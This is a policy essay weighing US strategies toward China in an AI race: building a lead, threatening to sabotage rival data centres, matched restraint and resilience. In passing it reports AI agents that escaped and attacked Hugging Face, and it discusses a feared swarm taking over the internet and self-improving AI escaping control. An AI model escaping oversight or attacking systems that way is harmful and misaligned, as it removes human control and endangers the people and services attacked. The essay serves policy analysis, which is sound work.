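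## Choosing a US policy when Chinese fears are uncertain

The US government has to choose an AI policy without knowing what Chinese leaders fear, and a policy that suits one possibility could do great harm if another is true. Chinese leaders might be indifferent to catastrophe. Some American opponents of regulation talk as if they were. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that a regulator would handicap America against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". Chinese leaders might instead fear both catastrophe and America, as Aschenbrenner assumes. Or they might not be racing to superintelligence at all, which is roughly what Kyle Chan and Alvin Wang Graylin believe.

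### Building a lead and bargaining from it

Anthropic wants Washington to lengthen the American lead so that democracies can get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. It also argues that a close race would be bad for safety because it would pressure companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in August 2026 that the United States led China in AI by about eight months, and thought that policy might extend the lead to more than two years in the best case. American and allied factories produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones. But the United States has access to only about ten times as much as China does, because Chinese companies also buy American chips, smuggle them, order chips through front companies and rent computing power abroad. According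 to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips rented in Thailand.

The most useful measures may be ones that Beijing resents less. IFP estimates that tighter controls on chips and chip-making machines could raise America's computing advantage above 100 to 1, which would add several months to its lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models could add about seven months, according to an American industry estimate, although chip controls would also help prevent this training. American companies can't yet stop a capable state from stealing their models, which could wipe out the lead overnight. Better security would protect the lead without looking much like an attempt to hold China down.

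A country with a lead in AI may not be willing to bargain with it. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a nine-and-a-half-mile head start should run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race. So the closer the United States and China are in AI, the more reason both have to cooperate.

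This is awkward for Anthropic's policy, because the lead that would persuade China to make a deal could also tempt America to refuse one. Fear of catastrophe might overcome that temptation, since even winning a race to superintelligence may not be safe. But Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use the threat of "throttling" to get a mutual deal. America would therefore have to be willing to give up some of its lead, or at least stop extending it.

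The lead might also be large enough to frighten China but too small to decide the outcome. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, points out that America was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to get the governments it wanted. He adds that people who favour racing seldom explain what they would do with a lead that fell short of total dominance.

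### Threatening to disable a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, proposed a form of deterrence. A state that tried to gain a decisive advantage would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing data centres. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

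The threat is attractive because it could deter Chinese leaders who fear losing their data centres, even if they don't fear AI. It might even calm a frightened China, which could stop an American project in the same way and so would have less need to race. But AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of *The Manhattan Trap*, treats the possibility of a Chinese strike as a danger. Chinese planners might gamble that a limited strike on American data centres would not provoke full nuclear retaliation, and they could be wrong.

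Deterrence also needs a threshold for attack that both sides can recognise. That threshold is hard to set because commercial AI may turn into a superintelligence project by small steps.

### Offering restraint that China must match

AI Frontiers calls for both countries to agree not to build superintelligence. They would first hold talks about the danger, and intelligence agencies and outside auditors would then check that neither country was cheating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft agreement and acknowledges that America would give up its technological lead and some useful AI, and that inspections might leak secrets.

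Goldstein and Salib suggested instead a joint laboratory, run by one American and one Chinese chief executive and controlled equally by the two governments. This would reduce each country's fear of domination. But the laboratory would have to stay ahead of all others, so it would do little to delay AI that nobody can control.

IFP proposes a milder policy in which governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. If companies reached the point of doing such research, governments would give them incentives to move people and chips to safety work or to applications of existing AI. This plan requires almost no sacrifice today, which should make it easier to accept than a ban, but compliance would be harder to check. Inspectors can see whether a data centre is running, but IFP warns that it may be impossible in principle to verify that a developer is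 using a training method only to make AI safer.

### Preparing for a race that nobody controls

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) base their strategy on the observation that an all-out race is itself a danger to the United States. "Rideout" comes from nuclear strategy, where riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever happens and keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter a rival's AI weapons.

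IFP gives some examples of useful defences. AI could find and repair flaws in the open-source software that critical services rely on, laboratories that sell DNA could screen their customers, and a federal early-warning system could look for new diseases in waste water. There isn't much time to build these defences, because in August IFP expected that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos widely by the end of 2026.

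Much of this should worry Beijing less than a longer American lead would, because a hospital with secure computers threatens nobody. Weapons to counter Chinese weapons are an exception. Hardening American data centres could also conflict with the deterrence that Hendrycks and his co-authors want, because Beijing could no longer disable an American project. Rideout does little about the danger from AI that America builds itself. Good defences might contain a moderately capable system that escaped, but probably not a superintelligence.

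### "Pace the frontier"

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed combining restraint with building a lead in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's escaped agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

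His plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that the evaluators can check whether the companies keep their promises. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments. Finally, the democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), the essay also asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. In effect, Amodei wanted China to slow down while it was behind and short of chips. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, takes the same approach, calling for legal limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement,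 and for coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". It rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan remarks that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy, so Beijing may take what private Americans write more seriously than one would expect. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts that pacing will need China's cooperation but wants to hold China back in the meantime. The objection is self-interested but fair. The Chinese reaction is also weak evidence about whether Beijing would accept a slowdown, because nobody offered it one without tighter chip controls.

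Amodei's supporters could reply that a deal would be worthwhile for China because it could get chip controls relaxed, and that giving them up first would leave Washington with little to offer. That is a good reason to keep the existing controls until there is a deal, but it is not a reason to rule out relaxing them as part of one.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wanted the two countries to use the September talks to start discussing how both could moderate the speed of AI development. The published results included a channel for incidents but nothing about speed.

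### How each policy fares with each China

| Policy | China is indifferent to catastrophe | China fears both catastrophe and America | China is not racing to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a lead | Makes Chinese dominance less likely | Buys time for safety but gives Beijing more reason to race | May start the race it is meant to win |
| Threaten sabotage | Can deter if America finds the project in time | Calms Beijing if the threat is mutual, otherwise drives work into hiding | Little to deter, and a false alarm could start a war |
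| Offer matched restraint | Works only with very good checks | Has the best chance of avoiding catastrophe | Easy for China to accept; mainly slows American laboratories |
| Rideout | Reduces the harm from Chinese attacks | Reduces harm without much provocation, but slows nobody | Still useful against criminals and accidents |

An indifferent China might still accept matched restraint. It would cheat if it could, because it would see no danger in racing alone, but it could also fear losing. Under the example's scores for Beijing, a leadership that saw no risk of catastrophe would prefer a perfectly verified deal to a race unless it thought it had more than an 80% chance of winning. China is behind, so it is unlikely to be that confident. Moscow accepted limits on missile defences for much the same reason.

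Building a lead is most attractive with this China too, but a lead makes American AI safer only if someone uses it to slow down. A lead would make caution easier, as Anthropic and IFP both expect, but companies also race one another, and an eight-month lead over China didn't prevent the summer's accidents.

The policies conflict most if China fears both AI catastrophe and American dominance. Tighter chip controls make it easier for the US to slow down without losing its lead, but they also make China less likely to believe American promises. In this case, it makes sense for the US to protect its lead with better security before imposing further restrictions on China, and to say what China would have to do for the restrictions to end.

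If China isn't racing, the greatest danger is that America persuades it to start. If we apply the scores from the Beijing example to Washington, America gets 0.96 by racing alone, barely less than the 1 from mutual restraint. But if its project draws China into the race, and America then wins three-quarters of the cases that avoid catastrophe, its score falls to 0.57. Mateusz calls such a race a self-fulfilling prophecy. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI, and critics pointed out that its report gave no evidence that China had such a programme.

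Whatever Chinese leaders fear, the United States would benefit from securing models against theft, fixing flaws in software, researching ways to verify agreements, and finding out where large numbers of chips are. It would still have to decide whether to slow down AI development.

### Whether Chinese seriousness is irrelevant

Aschenbrenner's argument implies that Chinese fear changes nothing for Washington. This is nearly right if we assume the United States will race regardless. China would then usually race too, whether it was frightened or indifferent, so learning which it was would hardly change Washington's forecast. But fear might still affect how carefully Chinese laboratories tested their systems and whether Beijing would report an accident.

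But a policymaker in Washington can't take American racing as fixed, because that is the decision to be made. The reasoning would go in a circle: America must race because China will, and China will because America is racing. Chinese fear really would be irrelevant if China would race whatever America did. People who favour racing often say so, as Mateusz notes, but it is a claim about how China would respond to American restraint, and nobody has seen that response. (A single company is in a different position. It can't stop its competitors, so it has better grounds for treating the race as given.)

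Americans who assume that Chinese fear of AI makes no difference could miss an opening for a slowdown, as could an analyst in Beijing who assumed the same about American fear. Many of the people building AI in America are frightened and keep building it. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to slow automated AI research, and in September three of the companies' heads supported a slower pace, although the companies haven't stopped building AI.

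Smith wants America to make China "properly scared", which assumes that Chinese fear matters. In the example for Beijing, seeing AI as more dangerous lowered the level of trust needed for restraint from 87% to 36%. But Beijing has already dismissed warnings from American executives as a trick. Records of real AI escapes, or tests that Chinese researchers could repeat on Chinese models, would be more persuasive.

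None of this shows that the United States should stop and hope China does too. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026), a critique of Amodei's case for leading, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But it also asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, a question that anyone who calls Chinese fear irrelevant needs to answer.

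### What a mistaken offer would cost

The best objection to offering restraint is that Washington might misjudge China. If the Chinese leadership were indifferent to the risk, or simply ambitious, the United States could lose its lead permanently. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) is based on this worry, which is a serious one.

The harm from a failed offer of restraint depends on how much America gives up before it sees what China does. Suppose again that Washington scores the outcomes as Beijing does in the example and would win three-quarters of the races that avoided catastrophe. Racing against China then scores 0.57 and mutual restraint scores 1. If the offer fails, America is worse off than if it had raced from the start.

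| What America gives up before China responds | America's score if China races anyway | Chance that China must match the offer for it to be worth making |
|---|---|---|
| A little of its lead (it would now win 65% of the time) | 0.51 | 12% |
| All of its lead (it would now win half the time) | 0.42 | 26% |
| Everything: it stops and never resumes | 0.16 | 49% |

A small offer is worth making even if China will probably refuse it. The figures are illustrative and depend a good deal on how dangerous AI is. In the example, the chance of catastrophe is 40% if both countries race. If that chance were 60%, a small offer would be worth making with only a 6% chance of success. If it were 5%, the offer would need a 49% chance of success, so someone who thinks AI is fairly safe can reasonably refuse to take the risk.

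An offer can also be small in practice. If American laboratories ran at half speed for three months while Chinese ones carried on as before, an eight-month American lead would shrink by about six weeks. It might shrink by less, since Chinese companies that follow American ones would have less to copy.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that pacing might barely set the US back. Accidents, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, which a steadier pace might have saved. On this view, America's real advantage is that it has about nine times as much computing power as China. A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast, so it could slow down for a while and then catch up. A slower pace would also give American companies time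 to secure their models against theft.

Parrack notes that this could go wrong if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate, or if the export controls failed. A slowdown would also do little to persuade Beijing of America's intentions, because Beijing will know that America could speed up again at any time and so is giving up nothing.

Some steps are easy to undo. A government can lift a cap on the computing power used for research, or allow a training run it had delayed. As part of a deal, Washington could let Chinese companies rent chips in American data centres, and cut them off if it collapsed. But it couldn't take back chips it had sold, research it had shared, or what inspectors had seen. The joint laboratory is probably the hardest proposal to reverse, because Chinese staff would keep what they had learned.

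The effects of even a brief slowdown could be irreversible near the end of a race. Losing six weeks of an eight-month lead is tolerable if AI improves steadily. But if self-improving AI needs only a few weeks to move far ahead, America could lose the race during a trial slowdown. Small, reversible steps are therefore safest now, and both they and inspections may be unavailable later.

Public opinion could also make it hard for a president to reverse a slowdown. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. America could also slow down without getting anything in return. IFP found that by August, 14 states were considering moratoriums on new data centres, and China would have no reason to match a slowdown that was going to happen anyway.

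### Signs that should change the policy

On present evidence, the most sensible US policy is to protect America's lead, build defences, and offer small limits that China must match before America accepts more. America should keep threats of sabotage in reserve, because a mistake could start a war. Any of the following should lead policymakers to change this mix.

| Sign | What it would suggest | Change in policy |
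|---|---|---|
| Beijing restricts powerful Chinese models that nobody has released, or reports an escape that no one else had noticed | It fears losing control of Chinese AI | Offer larger matched limits |
| Chinese laboratories slow down after a visible American slowdown | American conduct affects Chinese conduct | Extend the slowdown step by step |
| Beijing takes chips from profitable companies, or leading researchers disappear from public work | A crash programme has begun | Stop making concessions, build the lead and prepare to deter |
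| A large undeclared group of chips turns up after an agreement | China is cheating | Demand an explanation, then resume full speed |
| Chinese money keeps going to factories, robots and services, with no effort to pool chips | China is not racing to superintelligence | Avoid provoking a race and concentrate on defences |
| The American lead falls to two or three months, or China steals a leading model | America has less to bargain with and more to lose | Seek a truce quickly and strengthen defences |
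| Tools for checking AI work survive attacks by professional hackers | Stricter agreements have become practical | Move from speed limits towards a ban on superintelligence |
| An American system escapes and does serious harm | The danger is greater than Washington thought | Slow down even if China has not agreed to |

Most of these signs also have innocent explanations. Beijing might pool its chips to catch up commercially, and a researcher might stop publishing because a company wanted to keep its methods secret. Officials who already favour a policy will tend to read ambiguous evidence as support for it. They should therefore write down beforehand what would change their minds, much as IFP wants governments to set thresholds for dangerous research.

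Beijing's response to an American slowdown would be the most informative sign of its fears, but only if it could see the slowdown. The evaluators that Amodei wants inside every laboratory could help, and Anthropic says it has begun working with some. But Beijing would have little reason to trust an American evaluator, so Washington might have to show it some of the evidence.
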